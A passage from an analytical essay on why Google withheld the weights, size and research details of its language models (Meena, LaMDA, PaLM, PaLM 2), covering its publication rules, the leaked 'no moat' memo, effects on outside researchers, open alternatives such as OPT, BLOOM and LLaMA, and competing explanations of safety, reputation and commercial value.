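This is nearly three times the figure for PaLM. But Google pays for training once and for running the model every time someone uses it. With 37% fewer parameters than PaLM, PaLM 2 would do about 37% less arithmetic per token. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would fit on nine accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with fourteen for PaLM. Savings like these matter to a company that is adding a model to 25 products. (The comparison assumes that PaLM 2 is dense, which Google did not disclose.)

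Without the official numbers, outside researchers could not tell how much of PaLM 2's improvement came from more text, more computation or a better method. A lab that wanted to build a similar model could not estimate the cost either.

CNBC reported that Google and OpenAI, which had been just as secretive about GPT-4, gave competition as their reason for the secrecy. It did not quote anyone at Google saying this, and a Google spokesperson declined to comment. Legal risk may be another reason for not disclosing the training text. The Verge noted that such text often includes copyrighted material and pirated books, and that AI companies generally refused to say where they got it.

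Google could not release PaLM 2's weights and keep its size secret, because anyone who has the weights can count them. The weights would also reveal much of the model's design. If Google hid the size from competitors, that motive alone was enough reason to withhold the weights, whatever other reasons it had. This reasoning does not apply to PaLM or Meena, whose sizes Google had published.

### The February 2023 rule on papers

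Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, announced a new publication rule in February 2023 at a quarterly meeting of the research division. The Washington Post reported the announcement on 4 May in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, citing two anonymous people with knowledge of the meeting. They said Dean told staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the lab work into products.

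Dean had run the department rather like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 papers since 2019. The paper most useful to OpenAI was an earlier one, from 2017, on the Transformer, the architecture on which OpenAI based its GPT models.

The rule was less of a surprise to people who worked on language models. The Post interviewed 11 current and former Google employees, most of them anonymously. It found that conditions for language model researchers had become stricter since December, when executives declared a "Code Red" in response to ChatGPT. One former researcher said a paper could need repeated, intense reviews with senior staff.

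Many employees welcomed Dean's announcement. Viewers of the meeting's live stream responded with upbeat emoji, and one employee who attended said OpenAI "was beating us at our own game". Brian Kihoon Lee, who had lost his job at Google Brain in the January layoffs, explained the reasoning in a blog post that April. He wrote that publishing helps the whole field grow in peacetime, but that in what he called wartime, a company also has to consider how much its competitors gain.

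Others worried that another lab would publish the same discovery while they waited for approval. Some feared that managers would use the extra step to bury controversial papers, and the Post cited the one Timnit Gebru co-wrote in 2020 as an example. The restrictions prompted some researchers to leave. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a senior research scientist, resigned in February over what he saw as the company's lack of transparency about AI ethics.

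Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel told the Post that the company had used a comprehensive review process since 2018, had carried out hundreds of reviews, and still considered responsible AI a top priority. He was describing Google's checks on technology before launch, and in the quoted reply he neither confirmed nor denied the new rule on papers.

The evidence for Dean's exact words is therefore two anonymous accounts of one meeting. But Google's handling of PaLM 2 is consistent with those accounts, since it published a paper about the model when the products were ready and left out the model's size.

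OpenAI was also becoming more secretive, but Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, gave a different reason. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely. He argued that it makes no sense to open-source AI if it will eventually become extremely powerful. In the Post's account, Dean did not make this safety argument.

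### Why holding back papers goes further than holding back weights

Google withheld the weights of Meena, LaMDA and PaLM, but it published how it had built them. Other researchers could read these accounts, as Facebook's team did before building BlenderBot, and engineers could use PaLM's methods in smaller models. Under the new rule, Google also restricted what it published about its methods.

Dean's concern that competitors learned from Google's papers was well founded. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper was valuable to other labs even without the model's weights, because it taught them to train smaller models on more text. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. CNBC put its training text at 1.4 trillion tokens, almost twice as much as PaLM's. People were soon running LLaMA on laptops.

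Google had also learned from ideas that others shared openly, including one from EleutherAI that it used to speed up PaLM's training. If every lab waited until it had a product before publishing, Google would also get such ideas later.

The main safety arguments for withholding weights do not apply to most papers, because a description of a chatbot is not enough to run it without its filter. A paper could still help someone build a dangerous model, which might be a good reason to delay it, but launching a product first does not make the paper's information any safer. Launching first does give Google a head start, so the condition Dean reportedly set fits a commercial motive much better than a safety one.

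Google's dispute with Gebru had been about one paper with awkward conclusions for the company, but Dean's rule covered the division's work in general, including papers that would have made Google look good.

### "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"

On the same day as the Post's story, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo in which a Google employee argued that the company should release more. Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that they had verified the memo, which an anonymous person had shared on a public Discord server. Daniel (2023) reported in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, wrote the memo and published it inside Google in early April. The leaked text must be a later version, because its timeline continues to 15 April.

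A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had one in language models, because people working with open models were catching up quickly and cheaply.

His main evidence was what happened to LLaMA. Meta had published the code and withheld the weights from the general public, but someone leaked them within about a week. Nine days after the leak, a developer had the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Stanford researchers then released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions, and another developer did the same training within hours on a single graphics card. By the end of March, a group from several universities had released the chatbot Vicuna, which cost $300 to train.

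Much of this depended on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. A neural network stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices, so the tuned version is:

**W + B × A**

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, their product is the same size as W, but together they contain only 65,536 numbers. The training program therefore has 1/256 as many numbers to adjust. Sernau wrote that the saving could reach a factor of several thousand. People can also share the small matrices separately and add further corrections later.

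But LoRA needs the model's weights, W. Anyone with LLaMA's weights could try it at home, while people who wanted to adapt PaLM had to wait for Google to offer tuning on its servers. Sernau thought this put Google at a disadvantage because outsiders were improving a model built on Meta's design, and Meta could use their improvements in its products for free. Google had benefited in a similar way from giving away Chrome and Android, which let it shape what other people built on them.

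He recommended that Google cooperate with open-source developers, make it easier for others to connect their software to its products, and publish the weights of small versions of its models. He accepted that Google would lose some control, but called that control "a fiction" because anyone who wanted to misuse a language model could download a different one. He also thought secrecy was futile while researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking their knowledge with them.

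Sernau was writing about the weights as well as demos and products, and he treated releasing the weights mainly as a question of business strategy. He believed that withholding them hurt Google commercially, but someone else who also put commercial value first could have reached the opposite conclusion.

The tests he cited only weakly support his conclusion. He acknowledged that using GPT-4 to judge Vicuna against Google's Bard was a suspect method. He also reported that more than half of the time, people either preferred Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley, to ChatGPT or had no preference. This figure counts ties in Koala's favour, and he conceded that ChatGPT was still slightly ahead. The tests were also mostly short comparisons of chat replies, which can miss differences on harder tasks such as mathematics.

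The cheap models also depended on expensive ones. Alpaca and Vicuna started from weights that Meta had paid to train, and Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Sernau's remark that experimenting now took "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop" applies to adapting a model, not to training one from scratch. He did mention that Cerebras, a chip company with far more computing power than a laptop, had trained and published new models.

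The memo was one employee's opinion, not Google's policy, as Patel and Ahmad made clear in a note. They said that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. In July, Demis Hassabis, who by then ran the merged Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he thought the memo was real. He had not read it in detail but disagreed with its conclusions.

### The six-month embargo of 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter rules on publishing. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the tougher vetting and added bureaucracy were meant to protect the company's lead in AI.

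The new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that papers were harder to publish if they revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to wider research.

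The restrictions on the two kinds of paper suggest different motives. Delaying a paper on a valuable technique by six months gives Google time to use the technique first, which was also the purpose of Dean's rule. A paper about a weakness in Gemini, the family of models that replaced PaLM 2, may contain nothing that a competitor could build on. Making such a paper harder to publish protects Gemini's reputation, and users may go longer without learning about the problem. Some of Google's researchers had worried about this in 2023.

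The 2025 embargo was in some ways milder than the rule Dean announced. It lasted a fixed six months and applied only to some papers, whereas under Dean's rule a paper could wait indefinitely if nobody turned the work into a product. But six months is a long time in this field. On Sernau's timeline, outsiders trained a rough competitor to Bard less than a month after obtaining LLaMA. It is unclear from the reports whether Dean's rule was still in force.

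Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI software for scientific research, told The Next Web that the decision marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would now be as quick to release something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold is not an obvious example, because the embargo Nolan describes covers generative AI, where Google competes most directly with OpenAI. Her broader complaint that researchers would have less access to DeepMind's work is stronger.

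### Departures and a dispute over contracts in 2026

By 2026 there was some evidence that the publishing rules had hurt Google as well. Nolan reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the careers of AI researchers and engineers. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the company's researchers suggested that the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to do open research.

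The timing alone does not show that the rules caused the decline. Current and former employees also told Nolan about large pay offers from Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and poor morale. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected to work in a research lab and were "suddenly" asked to build products for Google. That complaint is related to publishing, but a looser policy on papers would not have resolved it.

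The departures support part of Sernau's argument. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60% had gone to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Google can delay a paper by six months, but it cannot stop the researchers who wrote it from taking what they know to a competitor. If strict rules encourage them to leave, the delay may achieve less than Google hopes. Dean left in August 2026 to start a company with three colleagues.

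A newer dispute concerns what employees may say outside their papers. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on their speech. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the researchers object to clauses in their contracts that impose a lifelong ban on criticism. Google's answer is that it does not hold people who have left to these clauses and that new hires get a different contract, but the researchers want it to change the older contracts too. While those clauses remain, employees who publicly complain that Google blocked a paper for a bad reason may be taking a legal risk.

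## How researchers reacted and what they built instead

By the end of 2022, outside researchers could download T5, UL2 and Flan-T5, but they had never run Meena or PaLM and could use LaMDA only through a restricted app. In 2023 Google's API let them send prompts to PaLM 2. That is enough for some research, but other research needs the weights.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examined which research can be done reliably without open models. They concluded that a chat window is enough to show that something is possible, or to generate answers that people can check for themselves, but they found problems with almost every other use.

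### What outsiders could not do without the weights

Repeating a result requires the same model, but companies change hosted models, sometimes without announcing it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can rerun them to find out why. Researchers outside Google could not run PaLM at all in 2022, as Biderman discovered when she wanted its results on a task she had written.

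Safety claims are also hard to test from outside, because a hosted chatbot is usually more than a language model. It may include filters, hidden instructions and a search tool, and users see only the final output. Someone who got a polite answer from LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen could not tell whether the model had written only polite candidate answers or the program had discarded rude ones. With the weights, or an unfiltered version on Google's servers, they could have counted how many of the model's answers were rude.

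A third group of studies examines the internal workings of models. Most methods of estimating a model's confidence in an answer, such as a medical diagnosis, use the probabilities that the network assigns to possible answers, and a service that returns only text does not reveal them. Asking the chatbot for a percentage does not solve the problem, because the number it writes may not match the probabilities it computed. Researchers also cannot trace a behaviour to particular parts of the network without the weights or equivalent access.

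There is a lot of this research. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights. They compared these with more than 130 publications that used closed models. (The two numbers describe the samples they reviewed, so they do not give the share of all research that needs weights.)

Michaelov and colleagues note that even researchers who have a model's weights may also need its training data or training code to explain why it behaves as it does. For example, if a model recites a paragraph, a researcher needs to know whether that paragraph was in the training text before calling it memorised.

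### Which Google models HELM could test

In November 2022, researchers at Stanford University published a large comparison of language models called *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). Until then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests. Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) point out in *Language Models are Changing AI* that the original papers on Google's T5 and on a model from Anthropic had no datasets in common. On average, developers had tested their models on 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios. The Stanford team raised this to 96% by running 30 models from 12 organisations itself. Besides accuracy, it measured bias, toxicity, and how well each model coped with typing errors.

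The HELM team tested two Google models, T5 and UL2. It could not test Google's PaLM and LaMDA or DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla because it had no access to them. HELM's results for Google in late 2022 therefore came from T5, published in 2019, and UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that the company had offered as a substitute for its larger ones. Even those results were incomplete, because T5 and UL2 could handle only 512 tokens at a time in these tests, a quarter as many as most of the other models. The team also sent each of them only about 406,000 queries, compared with about 850,000 for Meta's OPT-175B.

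The HELM comparison did not require anyone to publish weights. Anthropic and Microsoft had not released the models they contributed, and the Stanford team used them through APIs. One of Microsoft's, built with Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters, almost as many as PaLM. Google could have made a similar arrangement for PaLM without releasing the weights. Bommasani and colleagues thank Google for financial support, so it was not hostile to the project. HELM is therefore good evidence of what researchers lost when Google refused them access, but weaker evidence of what they lost by not having the weights.

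HELM also tested whether models had memorised text. The researchers took passages from 1,000 randomly chosen books, 20 bestsellers, and 2,000 functions in the Linux operating system's code. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. Some models reproduced text word for word, particularly larger ones and those trained on computer code. PaLM was larger than all 30 models HELM tested and had trained on both books and code. Google had run memorisation tests on PaLM, but outsiders could not run HELM's test on it.

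An API would have been enough for this test too, though the researchers could afford only enough API calls to try each passage once. They acknowledge that approximating a model's worst behaviour would take many more attempts. Anyone with the weights can make as many attempts as their hardware allows.

Bommasani and colleagues called for community norms that would give researchers "adequate access in a responsible manner". In slides about HELM, Bommasani argued that policymakers needed more transparency about models that companies had not released at all, and gave PaLM as his example.

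### What the critics asked for

The most detailed objection to closed models came in April 2023, when the computer scientist Anna Rogers published *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. Researchers compare a new model against an existing one, called a baseline, and BERT had been the usual choice for years. Rogers (2023) proposed that peer reviewers should not be allowed to insist on a baseline unless it was "open and reasonably reproducible".

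She considered a model "open" if people could download it, run it offline and share it even if its maker stopped offering it, and if the maker documented the training data for each version. A model was "reasonably reproducible" if someone with enough computing power could rebuild it from the published code and data. Her list of suitable models included T5. Her main example of a closed model was GPT-4, but PaLM would have met neither requirement.

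Rogers considered how relying on closed models would weaken common kinds of research paper. If researchers claim that their new method beats a closed model, they cannot rule out that the model uses the same method or was trained on more data. If they write new test questions, anyone who sends those questions to the company's API may be giving it training data for the next version, which could then score well without being any better. If they show that a chatbot is biased against some group, the company may block that particular output without fixing the underlying bias, and the researchers' unpaid work would make the product look more ethical than it is.

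Publishing the weights would have addressed only some of these complaints. Researchers could have tested a version of the model that didn't change, without sending their questions to its owner. But the weights would not have shown whether the test questions were already in the training text, which is why Rogers also asked for documented data.

Her claim that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" was too strong, since HELM had produced useful comparisons of several. Elsewhere in the post, she accepted that a closed model's score shows what is achievable, and she called independent analysis of commercial systems strictly necessary. Her narrower point, that a reviewer should not reject a paper for lacking a comparison with GPT-4, is much easier to defend.

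That point gained some acceptance. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for major conferences on language technology, now advises reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other research venue with a policy on closed models, and they report that researchers commonly use such models and that in many cases this use is growing.

Other critics were less concerned with weights. When Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, it said that risks remain even when training text is carefully vetted. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a co-author, with Timnit Gebru, of the disputed paper, objected that Google had not explained how it had vetted LaMDA's. Her complaint was about documentation, and even with the weights she would not have known what Google had removed from the text or why. The LaMDA paper later listed the types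 of text Google had used, but that list did not explain the vetting.

In April 2023, the political scientist Arthur Spirling published *Open generative AI models are a way forward for science* in *Nature*. He asked how another group could replicate a study if the training data might have changed or the company might no longer support the model. He also pointed out that nobody outside the company knew what texts the model was trained on, and that they might include people's direct messages.

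El Mahdi El Mhamdi's resignation from Google over transparency belongs with the complaints about documentation and publishing. Neither CNBC nor The Washington Post reported that he wanted Google to release model weights, and a company can publish all its ethics research without releasing them.

### Researchers who defended controlled release

Some researchers who wanted more access did not want every model to be public. Irene Solaiman had worked on the staged release of GPT-2 at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, she rejected the choice between open and closed and set out six levels of access to show developers the options in between. She did not recommend one level for all models, but she wanted developers to combine whichever level they chose with documentation and technical safeguards. She also called for people from many fields to help judge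 the risks and for investment in shared computing.

Solaiman's framework makes it easier to describe what Google did, but it does not specify where PaLM should have been on the scale, so a company could cite it to defend almost any release decision.

Percy Liang, who led HELM, and three colleagues proposed a review board for access to foundation models in May 2022, a month after Google announced PaLM. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, they objected that each developer was setting its own release policy. Under their proposal, a researcher would describe a project, the access it required and a plan for handling the risks. The board would assess the proposal and make a recommendation, and the developer would decide whether to grant access, which might be to an API or to the weights, depending on the project.

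Having a board review requests for access would have suited the HELM team and let Google treat a university lab differently from the general public. It would also have answered the objection that Google could not predict what strangers would do with PaLM, since the board would know who was asking and why. But the developer would still make the final decision. If Google's main worry was that competitors would learn from its models, a favourable recommendation would not have changed its mind.

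By October 2023 the discussion had moved on to what such access should include. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) took as given that companies were restricting access to their best models, partly for commercial reasons and increasingly because they worried about misuse. They investigated what outside safety researchers would need, extending Shevlane's idea of structured access. An API for ordinary customers returns text, but a company could build one for researchers that also provides the probabilities behind each word, or an unfiltered model, without letting anyone download the weights.

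### Google's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Complaints about secrecy are hard to compare across companies, so a group based mainly at Stanford scored the companies' transparency and published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. The researchers wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators about how a company had built its main model, what the model was like, and how people used it. They searched public material for the answers, gave a point for each adequate disclosure, and let companies dispute the results. PaLM 2 scored 40, compared with an average of 37 and a high of 54 among the ten companies.

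These scores are low even though most of the points were attainable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least one company earned the point on 82 of the 100 original indicators.

In the December 2025 edition, Google scored 41 for Gemini 2.5, close to the average of just under 41 for 13 companies. It was down six points from 2024. (Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper states that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed his work.)

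Google's scores of 40 in 2023 and 41 in 2025 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that it remained about as open. The researchers rewrote the indicators for the latest edition, making several stricter and leaving only nine unchanged. They also used a report that Google submitted, whereas in 2023 they had looked for the information themselves.

Google earned every point for describing the safeguards available to customers and 80% of the points for its rules on acceptable use. It earned none for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, or for the size and make-up of the training data, though it had published this sort of information about the original PaLM in 2022. Amazon, OpenAI and xAI also earned no points for model information, so by 2025 this kind of secrecy was normal among large companies that kept their weights private.

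The Index mainly measures documentation, and only one of its 100 indicators directly concerns whether a company has released the weights. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 32, well below Google, even though it had published the weights of its R1 model. Another company, Writer, kept its weights and scored 72. Companies that release weights score higher on average, but Wan and colleagues found that three of the best-known ones, including Meta, were among the less transparent companies they assessed. Bender's and Rogers's complaints therefore need different remedies.

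### GPT-NeoX, OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA

Other researchers responded by training their own models, four of which appeared within about a year. Facebook had done this with BlenderBot in 2020, but matching GPT-3 or PaLM required far more computing power.

| Model | Released | Largest version | Who could get the weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | Feb 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
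| OPT (Meta) | May 2022 | 175 billion | Approved researchers for the largest; anyone for most smaller ones | Non-commercial research |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone | Commercial use allowed, with a list of banned uses |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Feb 2023 | 65 billion | Approved researchers, until the leak | Non-commercial research |

The EleutherAI collective published GPT-NeoX-20B two months before Google announced PaLM. Its members argued that research on the safety and inner workings of language models depends on access to large ones, and that too few people had that access. They had also published the training text, a collection called the Pile, so researchers could check whether a passage GPT-NeoX produced was copied from it.

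Meta's reasons for OPT were similar. In the OPT paper, Susan Zhang, Stephen Roller and colleagues wrote that few groups could afford to replicate large language models, and that those available through APIs were hard to study because researchers couldn't get the full weights. Roller had made the same kind of argument for BlenderBot two years earlier. Meta also published the team's notes on the training run, including its breakdowns. The technology publisher O'Reilly contrasted this with Google, which announced its achievements in papers and press releases but let very few people experiment with the models.

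Even so, OPT-175B was less open than T5. HELM lists its weights as available for download, but researchers had to apply to Meta for this version, the largest of the OPT models. It would not have met Rogers's definition, because recipients could not freely share the weights.

BLOOM came from BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 volunteer researchers that Hugging Face coordinated. They objected that wealthy organisations built most large models and often kept them from the public. They trained BLOOM on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, using a French public supercomputer. Their licence let anyone download and even sell the model but prohibited certain harmful uses. This approach falls between T5's licence and an API, because it gives the developer legal grounds to object to abuse but no way to detect or stop it.

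Published weights had made BigScience's earlier work much easier. In 2021 it fine-tuned Google's T5 to follow instructions and released the result as T0, a year before Google released Flan-T5. It could not fine-tune PaLM because Google withheld the weights, so to get a model of BLOOM's size it had to train one from scratch, which took three and a half months on 384 accelerators.

A university could run the trained models. The hardware list in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* shows that eight Nvidia A100 accelerators, which fit in one server, were enough for either OPT-175B or BLOOM. The Stanford team ran UL2 almost entirely on sixteen gaming cards. This supports the estimate that a well-equipped lab could have run PaLM on two servers if Google had released the weights.

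Bommasani and colleagues found that the early replacements, OPT and BLOOM, performed worse than the best closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. OPT and BLOOM were useful for studying how a large model works, but a researcher could not assume that a finding about BLOOM would also be true of PaLM.

LLaMA came closer. Meta's paper describes the 65-billion-parameter version as competitive with PaLM, which had more than eight times as many parameters. Using the same rule as for PaLM, training it took:

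**6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations**

Training the largest version of Meta's LLaMA took about a fifth of the computation Google had used for PaLM less than a year earlier. Much of the reduction came from training a smaller model on more text, as DeepMind had recommended in its Chinchilla paper. At two bytes per parameter, the LLaMA model's weights fit on two 80-gigabyte accelerators.

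Meta also took one component of the network from Google, and labelled it "PaLM" in the paper. It is called SwiGLU, and Noam Shazeer had proposed it in 2020 while he was working at Google. It changes the feed-forward part of each layer. In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies the token's numbers, x, by a grid of weights, sets any negative results to zero, and multiplies what is left by a second grid. With SwiGLU, it first multiplies x by two different grids, W and V, and then combines the results:

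**output = (Swish(xW) × xV) W₂**

The multiplication sign means the network multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position. Swish is a smooth function, z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Suppose W gives 2 at some position and V gives 0.5. Swish turns the 2 into about 1.76, and the product is 0.88. If V gave 0, the product would be 0 however large the other number was. Each grid can therefore scale the other's output up or down, depending on the token.

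SwiGLU, the activation function used in both PaLM and Meta's LLaMA, requires three weight matrices in each feed-forward layer instead of two. PaLM kept the layers at their usual width, so they had 50% more weights. Meta cut the width to two-thirds, which brought the total back to that of an ordinary layer. It could make this change without PaLM's weights because Google had published the design. Meta also took about 15% of LLaMA's training mixture from C4, the text Google had prepared for T5.

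Meta said it wanted to let researchers without much computing power study large language models, and to show that publicly available text was enough to train a good one. The second aim matters for interpreting Google's decisions, because a developer that can match PaLM with public text does not need private conversations to do so. Using publicly available text could still lead to legal trouble, since LLaMA's training text included Books3, a collection that contained pirated books.

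Google's papers thus helped a competitor, as Jeff Dean reportedly complained the same month. After the leak described in the "no moat" memo, researchers who had wanted PaLM's weights in 2022 could use a similar model instead, though they still could not use it to check Google's claims about PaLM.

### What happened when Google switched off PaLM

Google closed the PaLM API on 15 August 2024, about fifteen months after opening it to the public. Developers could no longer prompt PaLM models, tune new ones, or run those they had already tuned (Google, 2024). The closure did not apply to Vertex AI, the company's service for businesses. There, Google closed PaLM to new projects on 9 October 2024 and set 9 April 2025 as the date for ending everyone else's access.

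Those dates appear in a notice quoted in a DeepLearning.AI forum thread, *Issue running Bison-@001 Model on my own Vertex AI set-up*, in reply to a user named Guillaume who had run into the problem. He was trying to run some example code. One step worked, but the next called text-bison@001, a version of PaLM 2, and Google's server returned an error saying his project was not allowed to use it. The notice recommended Gemini, which is reasonable advice for a programmer who only wants working code.

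A newer model is not much help to a scientist checking earlier work. If a 2023 study found that PaLM 2 gave worse answers to questions in one dialect than in another, running the same questions through Gemini would test a different model, so the results would not show whether the first study was right. Other researchers can reanalyse the original replies if the team saved them, but they cannot try new wording, collect a larger sample or check for a mistake in the code that sent the prompts. Anyone who had tuned a version of PaLM for a study lost that version too.

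Experiments on a closed model can't be repeated once its owner withdraws it. OpenAI released Codex, a model for writing computer code, in August 2021 and announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue the model. By then nearly 100 papers had used Codex, according to the European Open Source AI Index. HELM also tested the original GPT-3, which OpenAI has since retired, so those tests can no longer be repeated. Anyone with enough hardware can still repeat HELM's tests of T5 and UL2, whose weights are public.

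Companies could reduce the damage without publishing weights. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies let users choose an exact version, keep old versions running for a reasonable period, and give credible assurances that they will do both. The researchers know of no company that does all three. Rogers had predicted this in 2023, writing that for-profit companies had hardly any incentive to freeze old models for researchers. Keeping an old model available also ties up chips that could serve paying customers.

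Google was already selling Gemini when it retired PaLM 2, so it could have avoided that problem by publishing PaLM 2's weights then. But publishing them would have revealed the model's size.

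## Safety, reputation or commercial value: which reason fits the record

When Google announced Meena, LaMDA, PaLM and PaLM 2, it did not say why it was withholding the weights. Since then, journalists, former employees and Google itself have offered several reasons for the company's caution about chatbots. The models might have harmed people, embarrassed Google or been worth too much to share. More than one of these reasons could have mattered, so it helps to ask what Google would have done if it had cared about only one.

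### What each explanation predicts

If Google had cared only about safety, it would have kept a dangerous model's weights private whatever its competitors were selling. ChatGPT did not make LaMDA's weights any safer to publish, because ChatGPT's users could not download a model either. But once people can download one model, publishing a similar one adds little danger. If safety was its only concern, Google should therefore have ignored ChatGPT when deciding about weights, but relaxed somewhat after Facebook published BlenderBot or after LLaMA leaked.

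If Google had cared only about its reputation, it would have worried more about a public demo than about releasing the weights. A chatbot's insult is more likely to make news when it appears on Google's website than when researchers find it while testing the model on a university computer. Google would then have given researchers the weights before it gave the public a demo, and once it had accepted the risk of embarrassment from a public chatbot, it would have had little reason to keep withholding the weights.

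If commercial value was the reason, Google would keep the weights of its best models, sell access to them, and describe them in less detail as rivals gained ground. It could still give away weaker models, especially if they drew developers towards its other products. Google at first had a commercial reason not to launch a chatbot at all, because a good one might have taken visitors from Google Search. Later, it could sell the model as a service, which gave it a reason to launch the model but keep the weights.

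Google also faced practical obstacles to releasing weights, including the rights to the training text, the privacy of the people who wrote it, and support costs. If rights or privacy had decided the matter, Google would have withheld models trained on books and conversations, however small or weak they were. Support costs did not decide it, because Google published the 3.1 terabytes of Switch-C, which is hard to use, and withheld the 5 gigabytes of Meena. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, lists business problems that come with open models but does not mention support costs.

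The table shows how well the remaining predictions match what Google did.

| Google's decision | Safety | Reputation | Commercial value | Data rights and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld Meena | Partly; a similar model was public within three months | Partly; explains the missing demo better than the missing weights | Weakly; Google was not selling it | Yes |
| Withheld LaMDA | Yes | Partly; the weights stayed closed after Bard | Yes | Yes |
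| Withheld PaLM | Yes for the largest version, weakly for the smallest | Weakly | Yes for the largest version, weakly for the smallest | Yes |
| Withheld PaLM 2 and its size | Yes for the weights, no for the size | No | Yes for both | Yes for the weights, no for the size |
| Released mT5, Switch Transformer, UL2 and Flan-T5 | Mostly | Yes | Mostly; UL2 was a strong model after fine-tuning | Yes |

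Only commercial value readily explains why Google hid PaLM 2's size. Knowing the number of parameters does not help anyone write spam or get round a filter. The only safety argument for hiding it would be that other labs might copy a dangerous design, and Google did not make that argument.

Data rights fit the record well, but this is limited evidence because Google could have cited them as an obstacle for nearly any model. Almost every large language model has learned from text whose owners never gave permission, including the web pages in C4. Google released BERT despite the books in its training text, and none of the people who have spoken about Meena, LaMDA or PaLM blamed the training data. The explanation's one advantage over the others is that it covers the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, which was neither very dangerous nor very valuable.

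### Where two explanations predict the same thing

Either safety or commercial value could explain most of Google's decisions, because the same abilities make a model useful to customers and to criminals. The largest PaLM could follow a new instruction from a prompt alone, which could help a company summarise contracts or a fraudster write convincing emails. Comparing Flan-T5 with Flan-PaLM also fails to separate the two reasons.

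Reputation and commercial value overlap too. People use Google Search because they trust the results, and advertisers pay because people use it. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, said in February 2023 that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Microsoft, which sells workplace software, had more obvious uses for a chatbot. An executive worried about false answers from LaMDA might have been thinking of the public, Google's reputation or its income, and would have made the same decision in each case.

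The best evidence for distinguishing these reasons comes from cases where Google could have given outsiders some access to a model without releasing its weights. For the HELM benchmark, Anthropic and Microsoft let the Stanford team use private models through an API, but Google did not do the same with PaLM. Safety hardly explains this, because the researchers would have been sending test questions to Google's own servers. Commercial value does not explain it either, since good results would have advertised PaLM. Fear of embarrassing results would explain it, and so would an unwillingness to use chips and staff time on other people's experiments.

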